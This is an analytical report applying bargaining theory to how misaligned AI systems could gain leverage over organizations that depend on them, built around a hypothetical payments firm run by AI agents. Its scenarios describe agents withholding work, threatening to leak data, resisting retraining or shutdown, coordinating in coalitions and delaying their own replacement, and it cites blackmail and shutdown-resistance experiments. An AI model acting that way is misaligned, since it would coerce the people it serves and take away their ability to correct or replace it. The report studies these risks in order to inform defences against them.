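# Individual and collective bargaining leverage of misaligned AI systems over organizations that depend on them

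## What does it mean for an AI system to have leverage over an organization?

Leverage in bargaining is the ability to obtain something from another party because that party would lose more by refusing. Workers have it when a factory cannot run without them, and a supplier has it when nobody else makes the part. Organizations now hand a growing share of their work to AI systems, and some of these systems act on goals that nobody meant them to have. An organization that could no longer work without such a system might have to bargain with it. The system's leverage would depend a good deal on whether the organization needed that particular system or could use another AI system instead.

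Suppose a firm processes card payments for shops, and AI agents maintain all of its code. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands and editing files until the task is done. The firm rents several hundred copies of one model from an AI company, and these copies find faults, then write, test and deploy the changes. The firm's last engineers left two years ago, and nobody on the current staff could do this work.

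If the agents stop, payments keep clearing at first, because software that is already running can run for a while without attention. Then a security certificate expires, or a card network changes its message format, and the firm needs a code change that no one there can make, so within weeks it is losing customers.

An AI system's leverage over an organization depends on what else could do its work. Suppose one system's agents have been changing a firm's code for two years. If they keep the reasons for those changes in their own memory store, and any other model would need weeks to learn the code, the firm depends on that particular system and cannot do the work without it. If the code instead has good tests and clear documentation, and any leading model could take over by the next morning, the firm depends on AI in general but not on this system. Economists would call the rival models substitutes,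 since either can do the job. They would be complements if the job needed both, for example because one model writes the changes and only the other can release them.

Real firms have gone part of the way. Stripe's *Minions* reports that the payments company merges over 1,300 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) a week that contain no human-written code. The code supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year, according to InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026). But people at Stripe still review all of these changes, and the company keeps its written guidance in files that three different coding agents can read. Its engineers can also still write code themselves, so neither version of the story describes the company yet.

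### Dependence and the disagreement point

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that P(ab) = D(ba), meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B cares about the goals that A helps it reach. It falls as B finds other ways to reach them, but falls less if those ways are hard to use. The agents at the payments firm do the same work equally well in both versions of the story, but they have a lot of power over the firm in one and little in the other. Emerson also insisted that power belongs to a relation rather than to an actor alone, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. Power is also a potential, which shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse.

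*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labor and thought. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say, and a union loses leverage once the employer can use AI instead of its members. If that is right, much of human influence lasts only as long as humans are needed. Any single AI system would not necessarily inherit the influence that people lose, since an economy may depend heavily on AI and still be able to do without any particular model.

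Bargaining theory makes dependence measurable through the disagreement point, which is what each party has if bargaining fails. This is easy to confuse with what each party would have had if the two had never met, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes them. Before the payments firm used AI, it had engineers who knew the code. Those engineers would not come back if talks with the agents broke down, so the firm's disagreement point is now well below its position before it used AI.

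Suppose the firm loses $2 million for every week in which nobody maintains the code, moving the work to another model takes six weeks, and the move costs a further $3 million in fees and repairs. The replacement cost, meaning everything the organization loses and pays while moving the work to another system or to people, is then 6 × 2 + 3 = $15 million. For a firm that considers only this episode, that is the ceiling on what it would concede. It would rather grant a demand that cost it $10 million than refuse, but it would refuse one that cost $20 million. A firm that looked further ahead would worry that paying once invites a second demand. If any leading model could instead take over by morning, the firm would lose a day's business, roughly $300,000, and pay perhaps $100,000 to set up the new model, so the ceiling would drop to $400,000. How much the firm would actually concede below the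 ceiling is a separate question. A fallback, which is a tested way to keep working without the system, lowers the ceiling before anyone makes a demand.

### What a system without wages could want

An AI system that acted exactly as a firm wished would have nothing to bargain for, however much the firm relied on it. This report is therefore concerned with misaligned AI systems, which act as if they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. The words "as if" limit the definition to behavior. If a system reliably resists changes to its instructions, and does so by varied means, the firm can plan for that without settling whether the system feels anything.

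*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how such goals arise. On its account, an agent's working goals come from its training data, the rewards it received for good conduct and for solving checkable problems, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the agent's surroundings. These influences are vague and often conflict, and no person oversees how they combine. Agents at the payments firm that were rewarded for passing tests might come to act as if passing tests were their only goal, and might then resist stricter tests.

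Human strikers usually want more pay, but an AI system draws no wage. A concession here means anything an organization gives up to a system, such as more compute (processor time), wider permissions, continued use after a newer model comes out, or freedom from retraining. The second essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* counts resources, survival and protection from modification among the forms of power that an AI might seek, because they help with nearly any goal. After retraining, for example, a system may no longer pursue its old goal. OpenAI's published rules restrict similar aims. According to *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), they forbid a model to pursue self-preservation, the evasion of shutdown, or the gathering of compute, data or credentials as ends in themselves.

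The payments firm can grant only some of the things on this list. It can keep using the agents and widen their permissions, but the company that made the model decides whether it is retrained.

### The system and its provider

Much of an AI system's apparent leverage belongs to its provider, the company that holds the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes and that make up the model) and can restore, retrain or retire it. If a payments firm cannot stop using its model, the provider can raise the price, and the firm will pay. This is ordinary lock-in to a supplier, and it would work the same way if the model had no goals. Mohseni makes the corresponding point that if AI remains a tool, humanity is bargaining with the people who control it. The system has leverage of its own only if it can act against the provider's wishes.

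If AI agents stop working, the firm that depends on them can ask the provider to start fresh copies from the stored weights, an option no employer has with human workers. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026), a blog post about AI companies and their own models, concludes that leverage is harder for AIs to build than for human workers, even when the two matter equally to the company. The simplest strategies fail because the company restores the AIs from backups. The AIs would have to bring the restored copies into the movement or rely mainly on help from humans.

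How much a backup helps, though, depends on what caused the refusal. If the cause was something in one agent's notes, a fresh copy without those notes will go back to work. If the cause was in the weights, fresh copies in the same situation will probably refuse too, and the provider has to retrain the model or restore an older one. In the first version of the payments firm example, the agents' memory store may hold both the source of the refusal and the only good account of the code, so wiping the store to remove the first would also destroy the second. Backups are therefore least useful to an organization that depends on one system with an irreplaceable memory.

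### One system or four hundred?

Whether a system holds leverage alone depends on what counts as a single system, which is surprisingly hard to define. Suppose the payments firm runs 400 instances, which are running copies of a model, each with its own task and memory. All 400 share one set of weights, which the provider has fine-tuned (trained a little further) on the firm's code. Half have kept notes for two years, and the other half started this morning. Counting by weights or by fine-tuned versions gives one system, although the provider may have tuned the same original model differently for a bank. Counting instances gives 400, and counting only those with lasting memory gives 200.

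For simplicity, Carlsmith proposes counting each copy of a set of weights as one AI. He concedes that this has odd results, since one conversation with a chatbot may draw on several copies, and it seems wrong to call that a conversation with several agents. He used to prefer a more complicated rule, which grouped instances that shared a line of descent and worked toward the same outcome in the world. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) has the same problem, since AI systems aren't tied to particular hardware and people can clone or fork them, and it considers measuring the amount of computation instead. That may be adequate for a census, but it is little help in analyzing a bargain, where one needs to know who can refuse.

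Arbel and colleagues count AI systems by their goals, an approach that fits bargaining better, though they devised it for legal liability. Suppose nobody can tell the identical twins Anna and Betty apart, so Anna gets blamed for whatever Betty does. The law should treat them as two parties if Betty doesn't care about Anna, because punishing Anna then won't deter Betty, but as one if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants. Similarly, 400 instances that act for one shared goal can stop work as a single party would, but if each cares only about finishing its own task, they face the same collective action problem as human strikers. This rule is hard to apply because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

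There is some evidence that training can change what a model identifies as itself. Hao and Ho trained separate versions of five open-weight models, each on one of five answers to what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues that stated the answer and contained no wishes or intentions. The researchers then proposed ending different aspects of the model's deployment. Models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than models without this training. Resistance to ending the running instance rose by 52 points in models that identified with that instance, but by only 8 points in those that identified with their goal.

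In a second test, which bears more directly on replacement, Hao and Ho presented models with a proposal to shut down their current deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. Models trained to identify with their weights approved 74 percent of the time when the substitute was an identical copy elsewhere, and 18 percent of the time when it was an unrelated model. Models without this training approved 47 percent of the time for the copy and 58 percent for the unrelated model. The models only chose among labeled options in a single message, which is very different from working as an agent, but the results suggest that one system may be indifferent to a replacement that another would bargain over. Arbel and colleagues raise this issue about Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, which the company made partly because some models had acted to avoid shutdown.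 Preserving the weights doesn't benefit a system if its goals attach to the instance or to a group of instances.

When assessing leverage, then, it makes sense to count separate decisions to stop. This rule of thumb will be hard to apply to the 400 instances until some of them stop.

### Acting alone and acting together

Carlsmith's terms for AI power-seeking mainly concern humanity as a whole losing control of AI, but they apply equally well to a single firm. Power-seeking is unilateral when one AI is enough to bring about the result in question, and multilateral when it takes several. Multilateral power-seeking is coordinated when the AIs work together. Carlsmith's example is an AI monitor that approves another AI's conduct even though it can recognize the conduct as a problem. The two don't need to communicate if each suitably anticipates what the other will do. Multilateral power-seeking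 is uncoordinated when the AIs act independently. For example, the model at company A goes rogue, people turn to the model at company B for help, and that model goes rogue too, though neither helped the other or counted on its help.

A firm that depends on one AI system is exposed to unilateral refusal by that system. If the firm depends on AI in general but not on any particular system, it is exposed only to multilateral refusal, in which the systems it could switch to refuse as well. This requires a coalition, a set of AI systems that withhold work or make demands together. A coalition can lose members by defection, when one of them goes to work for the organization or reports the others to it. Carlsmith points out that anyone who predicts this kind of coordination needs to explain why all the systems are misaligned and how they manage to coordinate.

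Uncoordinated refusals could also halt the payments firm, but the models would have a weak bargaining position. If three models each refuse for their own reasons, the firm can settle with whichever asks for the least.

### Withholding work and threatening harm

So far the agents have only stopped working, but they could also threaten to corrupt the payment records or publish the customers' card numbers. Mohseni's model covers both kinds of leverage if we reverse the roles, since it describes the leverage of humans over AI. In the model, human leverage is (1 − θ) + γ. Here θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce independently, so 1 − θ is the fraction it would lose without human cooperation. The second term, γ, is the fraction that humans could make it lose if bargaining failed.

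Now let θ be the share of the payments firm's business that would survive without the agents, and γ the share that the agents could wreck. If another model can take over by morning, θ is close to 1 and the first term is close to zero. But γ stays the same, because the agents can still leak the card numbers before they are replaced.

Only the threat to withhold work, then, relies on the firm's dependence on the agent. A threat of harm relies on the agent's access, and it can persist after the firm stops using the agent, which may still be able to publish data it has copied elsewhere. The experiments that Arbel and colleagues cite, in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, involve threats of harm, since the target of blackmail need not depend on the blackmailer for anything.

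Threats to stop work and threats to do damage call for different precautions. Emerson's remedy for a one-sided relation, finding other sources of what one needs, weakens a threat to stop work but not a threat to leak information. Stripe runs its coding agents on isolated machines with restricted network access and no access to real user data or live services, which limits the damage they could do but doesn't reduce the company's need for them. For either kind of threat to work, the organization must also find it credible, meaning that it expects the system to carry out the threat if refused.

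An AI system can withhold work and do damage in the same act, as when agents stop halfway through moving customer accounts to a new database. One way to divide the loss is to compare it with what the firm would have lost if the system had vanished overnight with its work in order. That much of the loss comes from withholding, and anything beyond it is harm. By this test, an agent that never explains its code changes does no harm on any given day, but it increases the loss the firm would suffer without it.

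## How do one supplier and many suppliers divide the gains from being needed?

Replacement cost limits what an organization would concede to an AI system, but the two could settle anywhere below that limit. Bargaining theory narrows the range, and its predictions change sharply once a second system can do the same work.

Suppose the agents' work is worth 100 units to the payments firm. In these examples, a system that gets 30 units wins concessions that cost the firm that much. The calculations assume that a concession is worth as much to the system as it costs the firm, which will often be wrong. For example, keeping an old model running may cost a firm very little, so a system that acts as if it wants to continue could get most of what it wants with hardly any leverage.

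### One supplier and a possible replacement

The usual starting point is a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Under this rule, two rational bargainers choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without one. When the parties divide a fixed sum, the product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal, so each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted. If the sum is 100 and the firm and its agents have nothing without each other, each side gets 50. If a rival system can take over at a cost of 8, the firm has 92 without the incumbent. An agreement with the incumbent then adds only 8, and an equal split gives the incumbent 4.

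The parties need not split the gains equally. In a weighted version of the rule, they maximize (u₁ − d₁)^(1−p) × (u₂ − d₂)^p, where p is the second party's bargaining power. In this example, an incumbent with power p would get 8p. Mohseni uses p to represent advantages that the disagreement points leave out, such as patience, commitment and speed of action.

Of these, economists understand patience best. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which two parties take turns making offers and every refusal causes a delay. Each party accepts an offer once it is worth at least as much as waiting to make its own. If both discount the future at the same rate and the gaps between offers are short, they agree at once on an almost equal split, as under Nash's rule. If their rates differ, the more patient party gets more. With very short gaps,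 the system's share is r(F) / (r(F) + r(S)), where r(F) and r(S) are the rates at which the firm and the system discount the future. A firm that discounts three times as fast as the system would get only 25 of the 100. It is hard to guess how patient an AI system would be in practice, but one due to be retired in a month has little to gain by holding out for longer than that.

The figure of 4 comes from treating the rival as part of the disagreement point, and Binmore and colleagues explain in their survey why this is often a mistake. The disagreement point should be what each party receives while the dispute continues, such as a company's income during a strike. An outside option is available to a party only if it leaves the talks. The firm will leave only if it would gain more than by staying, so an outside option worth less than the firm's bargained share has no effect. If the option is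 worth more, the firm gets exactly its value and the incumbent keeps the rest.

Without a rival supplier, the firm would get 50. If it could get 92 by switching to a rival, it would not accept less from the incumbent, which could then get at most 8. But if switching costs 60, the firm would get only 40 from the rival. It would do better to stay and take 50, so its threat to leave would not be credible.

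| Cost of switching to the rival | Incumbent gets, if the rival is part of the disagreement point | Incumbent gets, if the rival is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 50 |
| No rival exists | 50 | 50 |

Which column applies depends on whether the rival can stand in during the dispute. If the firm can run another model for a week while it argues with the first, its income that week belongs in the disagreement point. If switching means a migration the firm wouldn't reverse, the rival is an outside option. With the earlier replacement cost of $15 million, the incumbent would get $7.5 million in the first case. In the second, it could get the full $15 million if the work is worth at least $30 million. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment*, and the rule that an option matters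 only if someone would take it performed well.

### A rival with demands of its own

So far we have assumed that the rival AI system asks for nothing. It might also want concessions, in which case the value of switching depends on a second bargain. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who bargains with two buyers, one at a time, and can trade with only one of them. One buyer values the good at h and the other at a lower value, l. An organization choosing between two AI systems is in the seller's position, with h = 100 for the incumbent and l = 92 for the rival.

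If nobody's behavior depends on earlier rounds and all parties are patient, the organization gets the larger of h/2 and l, which is 92 here. The incumbent keeps 8 and the rival gets almost nothing. But Abreu and Manea show that if behavior can depend on earlier rounds, the organization may get anything from 50 to 100, leaving the incumbent with between 0 and 50.

The organization does badly when it nearly always returns to the same supplier after talks fail, because the other supplier then puts little pressure on the first. It does very well if the incumbent expects that refusing would send the organization into long, fruitless talks with the rival. Abreu and Manea get back to 92 by ruling out both patterns. They assume that a supplier's refusal doesn't make the organization drastically more likely to deal with that supplier, and that the organization doesn't open talks hoping they will fail.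 If the organization meets a supplier chosen by chance in each round, it gets at least h/4 + l/2, or 71, so the incumbent can never get more than 29. A firm that returns to its usual model after every failed negotiation may therefore get less protection from its alternatives than their quality would suggest.

The incumbent's share also depends on how the bargaining is conducted. In one model in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, both suppliers hear the organization's terms at the same time, and the incumbent gets about 8. In another, the organization deals with one supplier at a time and can switch only when it is its own turn to make an offer. The incumbent then gets about 50, just as it would without a rival, because switching would only put the organization in a two-party negotiation with the rival, which would also hold out for half. A firm that sends the same job to several models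 at once is closer to the first arrangement, while a firm that uses one model and has a standby contract for another may be closer to the second.

### Averaging over who arrives first

Two-party formulas become awkward when several systems could each hold out. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, handles any number of parties by paying each one its average contribution. Imagine that the parties enter a room one at a time, in random order. Each adds something to what the people and systems already in the room could produce together, and its Shapley value is that addition averaged over all possible orders. As Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, writes it, party i gets

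Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (|N| − |S|)! / |N|!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where N is the set of all parties, the sum runs over every group S that contains i, and v(S) is what the group S can produce by itself. The factor in front is the probability that i enters last among the members of S, with everyone else still outside.

Shapley derived this formula from four requirements, and no other rule meets all of them. The payoffs must add up to the whole value, interchangeable parties must get the same amount, and a party that never adds anything must get nothing. The fourth, which has less to do with fairness, is that each party's payoff from two games played together must equal the sum of its payoffs from the two games played separately.

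In the payments example, nothing has any value without the firm. A single essential system adds 100 if it enters after the firm, which happens half the time, so it gets 50.

The firm and two substitute systems, A and B, can arrive in six orders. A adds 100 only when the firm arrives first and A second. In every other order, either the firm is absent when A arrives or B is already there to do the job. Averaged over the six orders, A and B each get 16.7 and the firm gets 66.7. If A and B merged, the firm could not do without them, and they would get 50 between them.

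With n substitute systems, a system adds 100 only if the firm enters first and that system enters second. This happens with probability 1/(n + 1) × 1/n, so each system gets 100/(n(n + 1)).

Suppliers that are complements get more by bargaining separately than by merging. If the job needs both A and B, each adds 100 only when it enters last, which happens in two of the six orders in which A, B and the organization can enter. Each gets 33.3, for a total of 66.7, but if they merged they would get only 50.

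| Systems available to the firm | Each system, bargaining separately | All systems together, bargaining separately | All systems, bargaining as one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| One essential system | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two substitutes | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Three substitutes | 8.3 | 25 | 50 |
| Ten substitutes | 0.9 | 9.1 | 50 |
| Two complements | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50 |

Many jobs fall between these cases because they need several systems out of a larger number. If n systems could help and the firm needs at least k of them, the systems together get 100k/(n + 1) when they bargain separately. If each of the 400 instances at the payments firm decides for itself whether to work, and 100 of them could keep up with the code, the 400 would get a total of 24.9 separately and 50 as one party. But if the firm needed 300, they would get 74.8 separately and would lose a third of that by uniting. Uniting gets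 them more only when the firm needs fewer than about half of them. A firm that can start extra copies raises n, which makes its existing instances easier to do without.

### Why a second supplier can be worth everything or only part

Game theorists also divide the 100 using the core, which gives substitutes much less. The core is the set of divisions in which no group of parties could all do better by dealing only with each other. Suppose systems A and B are perfect substitutes and A gets 10. The firm and B could drop A and share that 10, so the division isn't in the core. The same is true of any division that gives either system a positive payoff. The only division in the core gives the firm 100 and both systems nothing.

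If switching to B costs 8, B gets nothing in the core and A gets anything from 0 to 8, the same ceiling that the outside option produced. The Shapley value is 19.3 for A and 15.3 for B, even though B never does any work. With a single essential system, or two complements, the core contains every possible division of the 100, so it doesn't predict who gets what.

A procedure from Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, which Serrano describes, shows the reason for the difference most clearly. One party, picked at random, proposes a division that all the others must accept. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave for good, in which case the rest carry on without it. We can apply the simplest version, in which a refusal always makes the proposer leave, to the firm with two substitutes.

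If the firm proposes, it can keep all 100, because A and B could produce nothing without it. If B proposes, it has to offer the firm and A 50 each, because that is what each could expect if B left, so B keeps nothing. If A proposes, A keeps nothing for the same reason. A's average over the three cases is (0 + 50 + 0)/3, or 16.7, which is its Shapley value.

So under the Shapley value, A's payoff comes entirely from the chance that B disappears and leaves A essential. The core leaves out that chance, since the firm can always switch from one system to the other. The core closely fits a firm that can call five good models through the same interface at any hour. The Shapley value is more realistic where alternatives can drop out, perhaps because a provider withdraws a model or a regulator blocks one. It also has some support from economic models of ordinary commerce. *Bargaining, Mergers, and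 Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries* (Inderst and Wey, 2003) shows that a procedure of two-party negotiations between suppliers and buyers produces the Shapley value.

### When suppliers gain by joining

*Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to organize jointly or separately. In the model, the groups form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements.

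Goeddeke (2010) explains in *The influence of heterogenous bargaining strengths on optimal wage negotitations* that a firm can play groups of workers who can replace each other off against one another, unless they form a joint union. When complementary groups bargain separately, each can threaten the whole of production, and neither considers how its strike would hurt the other. The firm therefore faces the same loss twice, while a joint union could threaten it only once.

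Suppose either system alone would preserve *a* of the 100. Under the Shapley value, each system gets (200 − *a*)/6 if they bargain separately, and 25 if they bargain jointly and split the payoff equally. Joining therefore benefits them when *a* is above 50 and hurts them when it is below. For example, bargaining separately would give each system 21.7 if *a* were 70 and 30 if *a* were 20.

When several AI systems can do the same job, such as rival models that could all maintain the payments code, a demand from one has little force unless the others also refuse to do it. Systems that control different parts of one workflow are in a much stronger position. If one model writes the code and only another can release it, either can stop the work alone. They have no reason to coordinate, and would get less by making a joint demand than by making separate ones.

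Dividing its work among several AI systems protects an organization only if the systems can do one another's tasks. Four systems would together get 80 of the 100 if each controlled a separate stage, but 20 if each could do every stage.

Whether AI systems gain leverage by bargaining together depends on whether they are substitutes for the organization's overall results, and systems that do different tasks can still be substitutes in this sense. *Revisting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (Ide, 2024) makes this point about suppliers who merge. Suppliers of substitutes usually gain leverage by merging and suppliers of complements usually lose it, but this rule can fail when the buyer also deals with others. Patients may tolerate an insurance plan that lacks one of two hospitals but abandon a plan that lacks both, even if the hospitals serve different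 towns. Losing both then costs the insurer more than the two separate losses combined, so the hospitals gain by merging. Ide cites one study in which hospital mergers of this general kind raised prices by 7 to 9 percent.

Something similar could happen at the payments firm. Suppose one system answers customers and another checks for fraud. The firm would lose 10 if either stopped, but 60 if both did, because shops would leave. The systems are therefore substitutes for bargaining purposes, even though neither can do the other's job. If systems get half of the loss they can threaten, these two get 5 each when they bargain separately and 30 in total when they bargain together.

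There are exceptions when bargaining strength is unequal. Goeddeke finds that a strong union can gain by joining a weak one even when their members are complements. In the same model, two unions in one firm do equally well whether they merge or bargain at the same table as separate parties, provided the merged union's strength is the sum of theirs. The earlier figure of 50 for two merged systems assumes instead that they bargain as one party with the same strength as the firm. If they kept their combined strength, they would get 66.7, and complements would lose nothing by merging.

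Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, find that when unions bargain over jobs as well as wages, at least one group of workers does better bargaining alone than in a joint union, even if the two groups are substitutes over much of the range. A joint union averages the strengths of its members, which hurts the stronger group, and it moderates each group's demands because they leave less for the other. However, the model assumes that the firm needs at least some workers of each kind, so it does not cover AI systems that can replace each other completely.

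Upmann and Müller mention several German groups that chose to bargain separately, such as the pilots, the hospital doctors and the train drivers, who fought the railway company Deutsche Bahn for almost a year to get their own agreement. Each of these groups can stop a service by itself, so even under the simpler theory we would expect them to want to bargain alone.

### Leverage requires a chokepoint

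Mohseni's model of humanity and AI as a whole gives the harshest result for interchangeable suppliers. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. If x reaches x̄, the level that sustains human labor and institutions, the AI turns each unit of its own resources into κ units of whatever it wants. Below that level, it produces only θκ per unit. The AI may also give some weight to human welfare, and the two sides then bargain by the weighted Nash rule.

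Suppose the AI gives human welfare no weight. An agreement can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if θ < 1 − max(x̄, x(h)), where x(h) is the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's main illustration, x(h) is one third, so such agreements are impossible once θ passes two thirds, but they stop earlier, at about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power increases as θ rises. Even a side that the other badly needs can therefore end up with poor terms. A party with all the bargaining power gives the other only enough to keep it working, or its disagreement payoff if that is higher. By the same reasoning, a firm in a very strong position might give an essential AI system little beyond the compute and permissions the job requires.

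Mohseni then considers an AI that can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people. Each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. In the proof, every group names the payoff it requires, and the AI buys from whichever asks for the least. If the winning group asked for more than its disagreement payoff, another group could ask for slightly less, make the sale and be better off, so competition pushes the winning demand down to the disagreement payoff. Leverage therefore requires a chokepoint, meaning a source of supply that the buyer cannot bypass.

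In a computed example, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even without any goodwill from the AI. The rest of the population already needs the AI to be strongly aligned with it at θ = 0.5. Control of computing explains only part of this difference, because Mohseni also gives the rest less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If both parameters were set to the elite's values, the rest would also need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

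Mohseni proves the chokepoint result for human groups that supply an AI. Applying it to AI systems that supply an organization reverses the roles, so its assumptions need checking. The undercutting argument does not depend on the suppliers being human, and a related result in the same paper has AIs competing. When several AIs bid to partner with humans who can work with only one of them, the bids rise until the winner is no better off than the losers.

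Suppliers will rarely be exactly identical, since an incumbent usually knows things about the work that a newcomer must learn. Competition still limits what the incumbent can ask for, but only to the cost of switching. If switching costs 8, the incumbent can ask for up to 8 before a rival that asks for nothing becomes the better choice.

Suppliers in the proof also submit bids, whereas AI systems don't bid for concessions. This difference may matter less than it seems, because an organization needs only one capable system that does the work without demanding anything. That system is in effect a supplier that bids zero, and it might make no demands because its training went well.

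The assumption most likely to fail is that each supplier cares about its own payoff. A supplier has reason to undercut another only if it gains by winning the work itself. If two systems share a goal, and a concession to either one advances it, neither has a reason to undercut the other, just as the twins in the earlier example would not compete if each were content for the other to win. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as one party. A firm that keeps a second copy of its model as a reserve may therefore have one supplier when it thinks it has two. Systems with different goals could also agree not to undercut each other, though such a coalition might not hold together. Mohseni gives a coalition that jointly controls an input as an example of a chokepoint.

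Some of the result applies to AI systems only in a weaker form. A human group's disagreement payoff is what it has left after a conflict with AI. An AI system's disagreement payoff might be sitting idle or being retrained by its provider, so a system that made a demand and lost could end up worse off than if it had made no demand. Competition among suppliers also doesn't weaken a threat of harm.

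One part of a workflow can depend on a single supplier while several suppliers compete in another. Suppose two models can write the payments firm's code, but only a third system can release it. By the Shapley value, the firm and the release system get 41.7 each, and the two writing models get 8.3 each. In the core, the writing models get nothing, and the firm and the release system divide all 100. With only one writing model, the Shapley value would give the firm and the release system 33.3 each, so adding a second writing model raises both their shares. Adding a second system that could release code would raise the firm's share further, to 53.3.

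## What makes one particular AI system hard to replace?

The examples so far assumed a switching cost of 8 in one case and 60 in another. Much of that cost arises only after the firm has chosen its supplier. When the payments firm first rented AI agents, several models could have done the job, so none had much leverage. Two years later, the chosen model may be very expensive to remove even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

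### How competition turns into dependence

Many suppliers compete for a contract, and the winner then acquires things that are useful mainly to this one buyer, such as special tools, a plant next door, or staff who know the buyer's habits. The losing bidders have none of these at renewal, so the winner has an advantage over them. The economist Oliver Williamson named this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). It doesn't happen when the supplier acquires nothing specific to the buyer, which is why an office can buy its paper from a different supplier every month.

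Suppose three models would each maintain the firm's code for $10 million a year. After a year, the chosen model's agents are familiar with the code, and any replacement would need $8 million of extra work to catch up. The firm would now rather give the incumbent up to $18 million, in money or other concessions, than switch. Economists call it the hold-up problem when a supplier reopens the terms after the buyer has committed and would lose by leaving.

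Human suppliers and their customers both anticipate lock-in. A supplier that expects to earn more later will often cut its opening price to win the contract, which compensates the buyer in advance for some of what it will lose. The provider of a misaligned AI system may likewise have discounted the first year because it expected to raise prices in the third, but it didn't discount for the risk that its model might one day resist retraining, so the firm gets no compensation for that risk.

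Williamson's suppliers also lose if a deal breaks down, because their specialized tools are worth little to other buyers, so both sides usually want to settle. An AI agent may have no such reason to settle. If it acts as if it only wants the tests to pass, it loses nothing when it is replaced by a successor that also tries to pass them.

### What a newcomer lacks

An AI system can be hard to replace because its rivals are less capable. A model that leads the field leads it for every customer, so this advantage is separate from the fundamental transformation. Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that a large enough lead allows a provider to change its terms. They point out that Anthropic did not offer Fable 5, then the leading model, to organizations whose contracts forbid the provider to retain their data. Anthropic says that it needs the data for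 its safety work and doesn't train on it. Dinneen and Vagle accept that providers may have no such power if several compete at the frontier, or if models that anyone can download come close to it.

How much a lead is worth depends on the job. If the agents' work is worth $100 million a year and the best rival does it 5 percent less well, the lead is worth $5 million a year, or $2.5 million if the rival catches up in six months. If every leading model can do the job well enough, the lead is worth nothing. It would be worth far more if only one model could do the job, but such leads have tended to be brief. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the leader changes every month and maybe every week, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

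Knowledge that nobody wrote down makes a system hard to replace for longer. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of why the code is as it is, which documents never fully convey. In one of his cases, a group that had written a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) gave it to a second group with full documentation and offers of advice. The second group proposed extensions that repeatedly overlooked what the design already made possible and would have added patches instead, which the first group saw at once. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without such help, its original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

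Some more recent evidence suggests that AI systems miss this kind of knowledge. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools. One likely reason was that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Current models are much better than the early 2025 ones in the study, so the slowdown itself is probably out of date.

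The incumbent also has the notes its agents have kept between tasks. If these are ordinary text files on the firm's own machines, a rival can read them on its first day, but if they are in the provider's memory service, the firm may be unable to export them. Dinneen and Vagle describe another possibility, continual learning, in which a model's weights change as customers use it. What the agents learned about the firm would then be in weights that belong to the provider, and there would be no separate file to hand over.

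Setting up integrations and permissions can delay a replacement even when the new system has all the information it needs. The payments firm's agents have accounts on its servers, keys for signing new releases and connections to a dozen other programs. A new system needs all of these, and someone has to decide that granting them is safe. An incumbent that controls the accounts can also delay its own replacement.

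Finally, a new system needs time to learn the work. Reading the firm's code is quick and cheap. If there are 5 million lines at ten tokens (word fragments) a line, a model priced at $5 per million tokens could read it all once for $250. Learning what the code does when a bank sends a malformed file takes longer, because the new system has to try things and see what breaks.

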